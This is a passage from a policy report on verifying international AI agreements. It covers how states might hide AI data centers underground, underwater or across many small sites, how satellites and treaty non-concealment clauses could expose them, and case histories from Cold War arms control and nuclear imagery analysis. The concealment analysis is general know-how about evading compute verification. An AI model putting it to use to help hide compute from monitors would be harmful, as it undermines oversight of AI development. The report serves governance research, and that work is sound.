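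Sensors that detect vibration or other physical effects might help find underground work. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, only one of which includes such sensors. They don't estimate how small a site the sensors could find, and they note that concealment can suppress the signals.

### Shipyards and cable ships

Building an underwater site leaves no spoil heap, but it requires specialized ships and shipyards. Teague and colleagues count about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables that a large site would need. They assume a similar number of shipyards could make the sealed steel vessels for the computers. Satellites can watch those yards, and radar can find ships that have switched off their tracking transponders. But a cable that a state laid before monitoring began, or during ordinary commercial work, might not stand out.

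Existing underwater data centers are tiny by AI standards. Microsoft's second Project Natick module ran 864 servers on 240 kW off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. A site near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026, with plans for 24 MW, but it isn't fully submerged. A site of 150 to 200 MW would need 75 to 100 modules of 2 MW each, and Teague and colleagues found no independently verified underwater module that large.

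### Deliveries, repairs and people

The chips take up little space. A site of 100,000 H100e would need about 39,600 GB200 GPUs, or 550 racks. If a lorry carried ten racks, 55 lorries could deliver them, compared with 24,000 to remove the spoil in the tunnel example. An analyst is therefore much more likely to notice the building work than the arrival of the computers.

A site needs maintenance for as long as it runs. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about eight a day. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would have about 47 a day. Not every interruption requires a technician, but cleaning optical fibres and reseating network parts are manual jobs. On land, technicians' cars look like any other workers' cars. An underwater site would need frequent repair trips by ship or a large stock of spare equipment, which Teague and colleagues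 consider the main obstacle to training underwater.

Natick's servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land, which might reduce the number of trips. But those servers had no GPUs, and Teague and colleagues doubt that a sealed vessel would prevent faults in optical connections as well as it prevents corrosion.

People who work at a secret site may also talk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect underground or disguised sites to cost more and involve more accomplices than ordinary ones. If each person who knows about a site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 26% with 300 people and 95% with 3,000. The true chance could be much lower, because a state can vet workers and tell most of them nothing. Even a vague report could narrow a satellite search from a whole country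 to one district.

### Many small sites

An owner can also divide the computers among several sites, but this hides them only if each site is small. Epoch AI's plan for a 10 GW training run uses 23 sites connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers and at most five days to a 100-day run. Each site would still have at least 300 MW, so satellites could easily find it.

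*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a state could probably hide 5,000-chip AI clusters drawing about 6 MW each, whereas 100,000 chips in one place would probably be detectable. Twenty such clusters would together release about as much heat as the single site, but each would draw less than the roughly 10 MW at which satellites can reliably recognise even an undisguised data center.

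Training across distant sites is less efficient because the chips exchange data more slowly. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate that it would cost about three times as much as training at a central site if the connections ran at 100 megabits per second, a speed available to many homes. That would deter a company, but perhaps not a government that valued secrecy more than money. The technology is also improving. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in April that it had trained a model across separate facilities at ordinary internet speeds, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods.

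Finding enough chips may be harder than connecting them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that training the largest models over the internet is technically feasible, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power to do so this decade. That forecast covers groups pooling their machines, so it doesn't show what a state could do with a secret stockpile of chips.

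Dispersal also creates more places where secrecy can fail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, considers it highly unlikely that an illicit distributed training operation could stay secret (*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, 2026). Under the strict limits on unregistered chips that MIRI proposes, an evader would need tens of thousands of locations, with technicians visiting each one. The conclusion depends on those limits and on a system for tracking chips, and only a little on satellites.

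### How likely a hidden site is to be found

Rahman writes that the largest data centers "cannot be hidden" because they use too much power and land. Rahman cites work by Epoch, which located sites whose owners were not trying to hide them. The conclusion is sound for a gigawatt campus above ground, but the evidence doesn't rule out hiding a 100 MW data center in a mine.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They think a 100,000 H100e facility would be difficult to hide, but they don't rule out a hidden one. They rate satellites as effective at both 100,000 and 10,000 H100e when nobody is hiding the site. With active concealment, they rate satellites as only partly effective at the larger size and ineffective at the smaller one. These ratings are judgements, and they acknowledge that researchers have studied active concealment too little.

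Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to inspections, whistleblowers and monitoring of the chips, because a well-hidden site with good security would be hard to detect in images. But they see value in forcing an owner to hide, since the extra work exposes the project to other kinds of detection. Teague and colleagues similarly conclude that a finished site on the seabed might escape notice completely, but that monitors would have a good chance of catching its construction or repairs. They think a violator would more likely choose an underground or disguised site on land.

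The agreement among these assessments is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rahman, Scher and Thiergart all did this work at MIRI, and Teague and colleagues thank Rahman, Scher and Baker for their input. No published field test appears to have measured how often analysts find deliberately hidden AI data centers. The physical arguments are stronger than the estimates of detection, because a hidden site must release its heat, but nobody knows how often an analyst would notice the outlet and recognise what it served.

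More efficient chips will make hiding easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an annual improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times. At that rate, the power needed for 100,000 H100e would fall from 83 MW to 10 MW in about four and a half years, if the owner could get the newest chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that advances in distributed training could also make the largest training runs harder to detect physically within a decade. If an agreement relied on satellites to find undeclared sites, the satellites would therefore have to detect smaller and smaller ones.

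## Treaty protection for observation from space

A treaty can ban concealment itself. A government that sees a net over a building site can then complain without first proving what is underneath. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such a rule for missiles in 1972, about a decade after Soviet diplomats denounced satellite photography as espionage.

### How spying from orbit became acceptable

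American U-2 aircraft photographed the Soviet Union from 1956 until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. Flying through another country's airspace without permission broke international law, but it was unsettled whether the same rule applied to satellites. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, the Eisenhower administration decided to launch a scientific satellite first to set a precedent for reconnaissance satellites, although a military one could have been ready sooner. The Soviet Union set the precedent instead in October 1957, when Sputnik passed over other countries without their permission.

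Corona, the first American photographic satellite programme, had its first success in August 1960. That one-day mission produced more images of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 flights, according to the National Security Archive. Corona flew until May 1972. In another history, the Archive describes how photographic satellites located Soviet launch sites and showed the number and type of launchers at each.

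At first, the United States claimed a right to know about warlike preparations inside a closed society, while the Soviet Union considered intelligence gathering by satellite to be illegal espionage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space*. The Soviet campaign for a ban weakened once the Soviet Union had its own observation satellites. A US government paper from Khrushchev's time, released in 2015 by the spy-satellite agency NRO, already noted both developments.

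What satellites could see also influenced what the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit. Sidney Graybeal, a former US arms-control commissioner, described this in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). In 1964 the Soviet Union rejected a US proposal to freeze missiles and bombers, ostensibly because checking it would have required extensive inspections. From about 1966 American planners concentrated on launchers, such as underground silos, because satellites could monitor them more easily than the missiles themselves.

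### What the 1972 agreements protect

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements, which American and Soviet leaders signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) prohibited both countries from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the agreement protect national technical means (NTM) in the same words, except for the name of the document.

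Each article first provides that a party will use the NTM "at its disposal" in a manner consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. Neither text defines NTM or mentions satellites. The reference to international law excluded flights like the U-2's from protection, and a country without satellites gained no right to another country's images.

The next paragraph bans interference with the other side's national technical means, as long as that side uses them lawfully. Jamming a satellite or blinding its camera with a laser would break this rule.

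The last paragraph commits each party "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". A complaining party therefore had to show both intent and effect. Camouflaging a tank factory was still legal, because neither agreement limited tanks. The duty also "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep doing so. This exception worried the American negotiators. Six days before the signing, they stated that they attached importance to applying Article V to submarines in berths or being fitted out, but the Soviet side didn't join the statement.

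### Shelters over missile silos

The ABM Treaty also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries discussed complaints. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, and its rules kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

One Soviet complaint was about shelters over Minuteman missile silos. American crews had used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet since 1962 to keep bad weather off their work. In 1973 they switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres). Four to twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. In the commission, which first took up complaints in early 1975, the Soviet side argued that the shelters could be deliberate concealment. The US side replied that they were only protection from the weather.

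In early 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half, but the Soviets said the shelters still blocked the view. In November 1978 the Soviets added that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from silos for the multiple-warhead Minuteman III. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, without conceding that they had broken the rule. Graybeal considered the shelters the only real and legitimate concern the Soviets had raised.

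Shelters covered at most a dozen American silos at once, about 1% of the total. But twelve shelters that moved every four weeks could cover 156 silos in a year, so over several years the United States could have changed a large part of its missile force out of sight.

The United States had similar complaints. In early 1977 it saw a large net over a silo at a Soviet test range. Soviet officials said the Interim Agreement didn't apply to that work, but they later removed the net.

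American analysts also misread some of what they saw, according to a State Department report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published with the hearing. In 1973 they found new Soviet silos that would have been illegal if they were for missiles. The Soviets said the silos were for controlling launches, and further intelligence convinced the Americans they were right. In 1975 the US government investigated whether Soviet lasers had blinded its satellites and concluded that fires at broken gas pipelines were the cause. Publicly accusing the Soviet Union in either case would have been embarrassing and might have damaged the agreements.

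### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 US satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A network of such radars in the interior could have helped guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 km from the nearest border and faced northeast, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land.

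Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. That purpose would have exempted it from the treaty's limit on powerful radars, under an agreed statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. A photograph couldn't show how the radar would be used, but its location and the direction it faced were plain, and the building closely resembled Soviet radars known to give early warning of missile attack.

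The commission did little to settle this case. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how its role shrank during Ronald Reagan's first term, when press reports of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. In 1987 the Soviets let members of the US Congress visit the unfinished radar site. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviet government had already agreed to dismantle it.

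Satellite images revealed the violation long before the radar could operate, but an admission took six years. The rule helped observers because it specified where a radar could stand and which way it could face. If it had prohibited only radars intended for missile defence, the argument about purpose might never have ended.

### From SALT II to the end of New START

The 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, or SALT II, repeated the 1972 wording and added details, including a ban on shelters over missile silos if they impeded verification. The ban did not depend on intent, so the argument over why the Americans had put up their shelters would no longer have mattered.

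SALT II also added a rule on telemetry, the measurements that a missile sends by radio during a test flight. The other side could intercept these signals to work out the missile's characteristics. The treaty allowed each country to encrypt its telemetry except when doing so impeded verification. But a government couldn't say which signals it needed without revealing which ones it could intercept. Graybeal nevertheless preferred the vague wording, because the other side could have designed around an exact list.

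The US Senate never approved SALT II, though both governments said they would respect its limits. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of encrypting telemetry that the United States needed for verification. Later treaties replaced SALT II's vague rule on encryption with an exchange of telemetry data.

| Treaty | In force | Addition to the 1972 rules | On-site inspections |
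|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | Never | No encryption or silo shelters that impede verification | None |
| INF | 1988–2019 | Opening the roofs of some missile garages on request | Yes |
| START | 1994–2009 | Unencrypted telemetry, with few exceptions; mobile missiles displayed in the open on request | Yes |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Exchange of some telemetry; weather shelters allowed again | Up to 18 a year |

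The INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, contained the rule that helped satellite observation most. The Soviets kept a type of mobile missile that the treaty still permitted in garages with sliding roofs. On request, they had six hours to open the roofs and move the missiles into view, and they had to leave them there until twelve hours after the request.

On-site inspections made some of the earlier rules less important. New START's ban on concealment exempted weather shelters, which the Soviets had complained about, because inspectors could visit the bases. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, leaving a large building off the diagram of an inspected site did not affect the right to inspect it under START.

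New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the last treaty clause protecting the satellites that monitor American and Russian long-range missiles expired with it. Earlier protections had ended with the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. Both countries can still photograph each other from orbit, but no treaty now requires either to leave its silos uncovered or share telemetry. A 14-month gap also separated START and New START, but the INF Treaty was still in force then and protected monitoring satellites.

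### Why the rule lasted

The non-interference rule worked partly because both countries depended on it. A country that blinded the other's satellites would have risked losing its own view. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev, one American and one Soviet, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting national technical means (NTM).

Silos also suited satellite observation because they took a long time to build, stayed in one place and generally held one missile each. In 1978 the two governments officially counted 1,054 land-based launchers for the United States and 1,398 for the Soviet Union. An analyst could check such a count against photographs, silo by silo.

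Privacy let governments ask questions and change their behaviour without losing face. In 1976, for example, before the Americans raised the matter, the Soviets admitted that they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers. They agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until the dismantling was finished, and they kept to the agreement.

However, the record can't show how much went undetected. Everard quotes the reconnaissance specialist Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failures in the strongest verification system used between the two countries. But that system combined satellites with declarations and inspections, so its record is weaker evidence about SALT I, which relied on satellites and presumably spies.

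### What AI proposals ask of national technical means

Wasil and colleagues use "national technical means" more broadly than the 1972 agreements do. They include any method that doesn't need the suspected country's approval, such as rewarding whistleblowers, searching customs records and obtaining electricity data through espionage. A clause copied from SALT would probably not protect most of these methods, because stealing grid data is a crime in the country where it happens and a whistleblower is not really a "technical means". Wasil and colleagues also suggest that commitments like those in START would make satellites more effective by preventing interference and requiring countries to exchange data.

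Other proposals give satellites a smaller part. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the computing a country declares and making sure it has no undeclared computing. They propose six layers, including security features in chips and interviews with staff. National intelligence is another layer, but third parties can't easily check its findings. They place satellite images outside the six layers, among the "less robust" supplements.

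*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for buildings. It suggests that inspectors count the declared chips and then monitor them with security cameras. Satellite images could then be used to check whether construction at declared sites matches the declarations and to look for large undeclared sites. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) notes that chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with much of a physical footprint, so satellites could detect little else.

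### How far a data center resembles a silo

Unlike missile silos, most large AI data centers belong to companies and have legitimate civilian uses, so a treaty would have to oblige each government to control what private builders cover up. A company might screen its chillers to reduce noise, or keep a project quiet to stop land prices rising. Under the 1972 wording, such a screen would break the rule only if it was deliberate concealment.

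The exception for existing practice would also weaken a copied clause. Data centers already have roofs, and some have indoor substations or no visible fans. All of this would count as current construction practice, so a country could keep building this way even if observers could see very little.

Limits on AI data centers are harder to verify from space than limits on missile silos, mainly because the computing capacity a treaty would limit is inside the building. Counting silos gave a good estimate of the number of missiles ready to launch, but a megawatt of IT power can correspond to from 480 to at least 1,350 H100 equivalents.

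SALT II's negotiators had a similar problem with warheads, which are invisible inside a missile, so they counted launchers by type. If a country had tested a type of launcher with multiple-warhead missiles, every operational launcher of that type counted toward the limit on such launchers, whatever was in it. An AI treaty could likewise count every megawatt as if it powered the best chips the country could obtain. If those were GB200s, a 100 MW building full of H100s would count as 121,000 H100e instead of 67,500. Owners of older buildings would object, but an inspector wouldn't need to know which chips were there.

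SALT II used another method for bombers. Aircraft that a country didn't want counted as carriers of long-range cruise missiles had to have "functionally related observable differences" from those that were counted. The difference had to affect what the aircraft could do, so a painted stripe wouldn't be enough. For a data center, the obvious candidate is cooling, since a site that can remove only 20 MW of heat can't run 100 MW of chips for long. But a rule based on cooling would limit only total power, so the owner could still replace ordinary servers with AI chips up to 20 MW.

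### What a non-concealment clause could cover

The most useful duty might be advance notice of large sites. Each government could declare the location, planned power and opening date of every data center above a threshold such as 10 MW, roughly the smallest size that satellites can reliably recognise when a site isn't concealed. A large site missing from the list would be a violation whatever its purpose, so an observer would have to show only that it was a data center above the threshold, which is much easier than showing what its chips were doing. The list could be manageable. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were 335 to 1,325 such sites worldwide, fewer than the 2,452 launchers the Americans and Soviets counted in 1978, though there are probably many more sites now.

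A clause could also require external cooling equipment to stay visible from above. It should follow SALT II's shelter rule and prohibit any cover that impedes verification, regardless of the owner's reason. Noise barriers could stand beside cooling fans but not over them. Buildings without outdoor fans would need a separate rule, such as a requirement to declare their cooling capacity, which inspectors could check.

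A treaty could require builders to leave foundations and equipment yards uncovered for a fixed period during construction. If a satellite passes daily with a 30% chance of clear sky each time, and the days are independent, a 14-day period gives a 99% chance of at least one clear view. In a wet season with a 5% chance of clear sky per pass, that falls to 51%, so the period should depend on the local climate. The treaty would also have to define when a cover counts as a building, since Meta runs AI servers in large tents.

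The INF Treaty's practice of opening missile garage roofs to satellites has no good equivalent for data centers. A garage could stay open for several hours without harming the missile, but nobody can take the roof off a running data center. Even with the roof off, racks of AI chips and racks of ordinary servers might look much alike from orbit. Inspectors would have to visit instead. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors demand access to any site at short notice with no right of refusal, though no country has yet invoked that provision.

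Disputes would need to be resolved faster than they were for missiles. The dispute over the shelters took about four years to resolve, and the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar took about six. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to build, and a prohibited training run might take only a few more months. A private commission could still help clear up misunderstandings, but it would need deadlines, such as an explanation within two weeks and a visit within a month.

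The mutual benefit is also less certain than in 1972, when both parties had their own satellites. Many members of a wide AI agreement would have none and would depend on allies or commercial vendors. The old non-interference rule covers a state's own means of verification, and it is unclear whether it would protect images that a government buys. It would not oblige a vendor to sell them. In 2026, for example, Planet withheld images of the Middle East at the US government's request, which involved no interference with a satellite.

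### The targeting objection

The information that makes a data center easy to verify also makes it easy to attack. A declaration would give its coordinates, and an attacker could stop the computers by destroying the uncovered cooling equipment or transformers. Planet also cited the risk of targeting when it first delayed its images.

Baker replies that governments accepted comparable risks in nuclear arms control. Nearly all countries disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The weapon bases are a weak precedent for data centers, because both countries had hardened silos and submarines that could survive an attack, and data centers have no such protection. Nuclear power plants are a closer match, since they are large civilian sites that can't move.

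The risk added by declaring a site depends on how much an enemy already knows about it. Outsiders have located 96 large sites and published the results, so declaring those would reveal little. Declaring smaller sites, or a government project that nobody had found, would reveal more. Governments could reduce the risk by exchanging lists confidentially.

Governments could also promise not to attack one another's declared sites. India and Pakistan signed an agreement of this kind for their nuclear installations in 1988, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Governments might break such a promise in a major war, but it would give them a reason to declare their sites, because only declared sites would be protected.

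## What nongovernmental nuclear analysts teach

Researchers outside government have used satellite images to check claims about nuclear weapons since about 2000, and the people who track AI data centers have copied much of their practice. Before then, almost all sharp images from orbit came from military satellites and stayed secret. In 1999 an American company launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite to take images at one-metre resolution, and even a small institute could then buy a picture of a foreign nuclear site. Intelligence agencies no longer controlled what the public could see, though they still had better satellites, as well as spies and intercepted messages.

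### Natanz and Arak

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group told a Washington press conference that Iran had secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak, according to the National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002). The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a small research organisation in Washington, used the group's information to locate the sites and bought satellite images of both. A caption in Islamweb's *U.S. Has New Evidence of Iran Nuclear Program* dates the Natanz image to 16 September.

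On 12 December, ISIS published Albright and Hinderstein (2002), *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, which concluded that Arak appeared to be a plant for making heavy water, which some reactors need. Albright and Hinderstein thought it unlikely that Natanz would make reactor fuel, despite the opposition group's claim. They judged from the type of buildings that the site might be an enrichment plant, most likely one with gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs.

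The analysts were right about the centrifuges at Natanz. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) reports that by March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks countries' nuclear declarations, had described the machines there as sophisticated.

However, the images were only part of the evidence. The tip supplied the locations, and the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) also relied on confidential sources. ISIS later wrote that the IAEA had already worked out the purpose of both sites that autumn from commercial images and information from member governments. The Arms Control Association reported that Iran had told the agency in September that it was building new facilities. ISIS added pictures that anyone could examine.

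The timing of the images also helped. A day after CNN broadcast them, the US State Department accused Iran of planning to harden and bury the site, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003). A picture taken a year or two later would have shown much less, just as a late picture of a data hall misses the foundations.

### Silo fields in China

In September 2019, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported new missile silos at a training area near Jilantai, in northern China. The Pentagon credited the discovery in its 2020 report to Congress, according to the FAS paper *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*. Builders had put shelters over the silos, so analysts learned what such a shelter looked like.

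In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a former fellow of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, found 120 more sites with similar shelters in the desert near Yumen, Gansu province. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, explain that the discovery depended on Planet's near-daily images at 3 m resolution. A typical shelter covers about 4,100 square metres, or over 450 pixels at that resolution. The sites are spread over 700 square miles (1,800 square kilometres), while one high-resolution image covers about 30 square miles, so covering the whole area would have taken at least 24 high-resolution images, which nobody had a reason to order.

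On 26 July, FAS announced a second field, near Hami, with about 110 silos. On 12 August, a US Air Force research institute reported a third field, near Ordos, with at least 29 (Bugos and Masterson 2021, *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*). The institute's analyst used free Sentinel-2 images, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*. A round shelter at Ordos covers about 47 Sentinel-2 pixels, which is enough to notice it but not to identify it without the earlier examples.

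Some people, including some in the Chinese media, suggested that the suspected missile silos in China were wind farms. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had found structures elsewhere in China with a similar pattern but much shorter spacing, and sharper images showed that those were for windmills. By late 2021, builders had removed over 40 of the shelters at the suspected silos, exposing what looked like silo hatches, according to FAS's *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*.

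US officials quickly endorsed the findings. Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear weapons, wrote that "the public has discovered what we have been saying all along" in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* (2021). Officials had predicted for years that China would at least double its arsenal but had given the public no details, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *China's nuclear missile silo expansion* (2021). The endorsement is useful, but the military was also citing China's growth to justify its own modernisation, and the exposed hatches are better evidence because anyone can check them.

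The Pentagon's 2023 report judged that China had probably finished the three fields in 2022, with at least 300 silos, and had loaded some of them (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD's New China Report Details CCP's Growing Military Arsenal*). In December 2025 the Pentagon raised the number of loaded silos to more than 100. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that FAS still watches the fields and hasn't found enough evidence in commercial images to corroborate that figure. The Pentagon may have learned it from spies or intercepted signals. Outsiders could count the silos but couldn't tell how many held missiles, and they face a similar limit with data centers, where they can count the chillers but not the chips inside.

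### Yongbyon

Several groups have watched North Korea's main nuclear complex, Yongbyon, for years. One of them, 38 North in Washington, used dated images to trace the construction of a new building there. The images show a grid of holes in the ground on 9 December 2024. By late January, an old building between the holes was gone and a security wall was going up. The new building's frame was up by 30 March, and its exterior was complete by 26 May.

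38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) compares the new building at Yongbyon with a suspected uranium enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. The new building measured about 120 by 47 metres, and the one at Kangson 116 by 47. Both had a large central hall surrounded by offices. The pillars probably supported a suspended floor, which would protect centrifuges from vibration. 38 North called the new building a "suspected" enrichment facility and noted that it differed from the known enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

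This caution was sensible because Kangson was itself only a suspected plant, and a mistake about it would have carried over to any site identified by comparison with it. The outside analyses also weren't fully independent. The IAEA's director general pointed out the resemblance to Kangson a day before Jeffrey Lewis and Sam Lair published the same comparison, according to The Japan Times (2025). 38 North's article also cites the IAEA.

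A year later, North Korea released photographs from inside the building. The country's leader, Kim Jong Un, visited an enrichment plant on 3 June 2026, and the verification research group VERTIC identified the plant as the new building (International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026)). The IAEA reached the same conclusion by comparing the photographs with satellite images taken during construction, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. The IAEA also found that the building could hold up to 28 cascades, which are groups of connected centrifuges.

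Analysts on the blog Arms Control Wonk had estimated that the similar hall at Kangson held 24 cascades, so comparing the buildings' sizes would have given a fairly close estimate. But the IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade had, how well the centrifuges performed or how much they ran, according to Financial News (2026).

The news service NK Pro reported upgrades to Yongbyon's older enrichment plant in September 2026, before the IAEA confirmed them in November, according to Zwirko (2026) in *UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*. In *Keeping up with the Kangs*, Lair and two colleagues (2026) describe a small L-shaped addition that they thought was probably for more centrifuges, though its awkward position meant it could have been for offices or some other support role.

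Signs of operation at Yongbyon are much like those at data centers. On 5 December 2025, with snow on the ground, a satellite image showed warm water flowing from a reactor's cooling system and steam above the turbine building (Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025)). The reactor was therefore running, but the image didn't show how much power it was producing.

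### Three thousand warheads

In 2011 a Georgetown University study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, about ten times most estimates. VOA reported that Phillip Karber, who led the study, had worked with students for three years, and that 20 of them translated 1.5 million Chinese characters. The study described some 3,000 miles (4,800 km) of military tunnels. The tunnels were real, but their length didn't reliably indicate the number of warheads, just as a building's floor area doesn't reliably indicate its computing capacity.

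Kristensen, in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, tested the number against the material China would have needed:

| Material | Needed for 3,000 warheads | China's estimated stock |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade plutonium | 9–12 tonnes | 1.8 tonnes |
| Highly enriched uranium | 45–75 tonnes | 16 tonnes |

China had at most a fifth of the plutonium needed for 3,000 warheads, and Kristensen estimated that it had about 240. The Pentagon later put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024, after several years of fast growth, which also makes 3,000 implausible.

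Weak sourcing made the error worse. Karber's slides attributed a figure of 2,350 warheads to Chinese data from 1995. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* (2011) that the blog post Karber cited gave a Hong Kong magazine as its source. Kulacki went to Hong Kong and found the magazine article. Its numbers seem to come from a 1986 piece by an American in *Navy International*, according to Lewis's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), on Arms Control Wonk. An American estimate had probably returned to the United States labelled as Chinese data. Lewis's post is openly scornful, but it lays out each step so that readers can check it.

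The study also misread an image of a valley near Kunming, in southern China, identifying it as a base for DF-31 missiles, apparently because of a post in an online forum. Kristensen placed the outline of a DF-31 launcher over the image at the same scale and found the roads and supposed tunnel entrances too narrow for it. He thought the site looked more like a munitions depot. The same check before publication would have caught the mistake.

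The estimate appeared in the Washington Post before the report came out, and headlines about thousands of hidden warheads followed. Kristensen expected readers to remember the headlines longer than the corrections.

### A cotton mill in Syria

Official investigators make similar mistakes. In November 2011 the Associated Press (2011) reported that UN investigators had identified a complex in Al-Hasakah, Syria, that closely matched plans for an enrichment plant that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied to Libya. The building appeared to be a cotton-spinning plant, and the investigators had found no sign of nuclear work there.

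According to the Lincoln Daily News version of the story, the IAEA had searched images of the Middle East because its investigators believed that Khan had another government as a customer. A Kuwaiti newspaper had claimed that Syria had a secret nuclear programme in the city, and the investigators picked out the city's largest industrial complex.

Confirmation bias can work this way even when everyone is careful. The investigators were looking for a match and had no baseline for how often ordinary factories would also match. Suppose one large factory in a hundred resembles the plans by chance. A search of 500 factories would then turn up about five matches, even if none contained a centrifuge.

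Lewis was doubtful from the start and asked in an October post what had drawn attention to the building (Lewis 2011). A German reporter, Paul-Anton Krüger, then tracked down an engineer who had once lived in the city. The engineer had visited the factory in 1991 and seen it spinning cotton and polyester. Lewis found a coarse Landsat image from May 1984 and lined it up with a recent one using the river and roads. The factory was already there, at least 14 years before the correspondence between Khan and a Syrian official that had helped to raise suspicion (Arms Control Wonk 2011).

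Old images are an easy way to test such claims. This test couldn't rule out a later conversion, but the engineer's account and the lack of any sign of nuclear use made one unlikely.

### Habits that reduce errors

The better analysts now separate what they see from what they infer. In its articles on the silo fields, FAS used words like "suspected" and "probable", warned readers about confirmation bias and published coordinates. CSIS, a Washington research institute, gave coordinates for the new building at Yongbyon in June 2025 and left its purpose open pending more information. With the coordinates, anyone who doubts an identification can order another image of the same place.

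Lewis and Eveleth published their disagreement as well as their finding. Lewis leaned strongly toward thinking that China was building more silos than missiles, so that an attacker wouldn't know which ones to hit. Eveleth was neutral. They also corrected an earlier statement that construction had begun after February 2021, because older images showed work from March 2020.

Several groups checking one site can catch errors if they don't all start from the same tip. Ground photographs are a stronger check, as they were at Yongbyon, but governments choose which ones to release. Inspectors had to visit Kumchang-ri to learn that the tunnels there were empty.

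The Berkeley Protocol, published in 2020 by the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, tells investigators who work from public sources to consider whom their work might harm. It was written for human rights cases, so it doesn't settle how much detail to publish about a data center's power supply or cooling plant.

### How the IAEA uses images

Governments declare to the IAEA where their nuclear material is, and inspectors check the amounts. Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that many countries have accepted, a government also describes each building on its nuclear sites and what it is for. Analysts compare these descriptions with recent satellite images. If an image shows an undeclared building, or a declared warehouse with heavy cooling equipment, the agency can ask for an explanation and send inspectors, normally with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors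 also use the images to plan which buildings to visit.

According to Baker, the agency relies on its own analysis and voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to detect undeclared sites. An earlier system that focused on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones.

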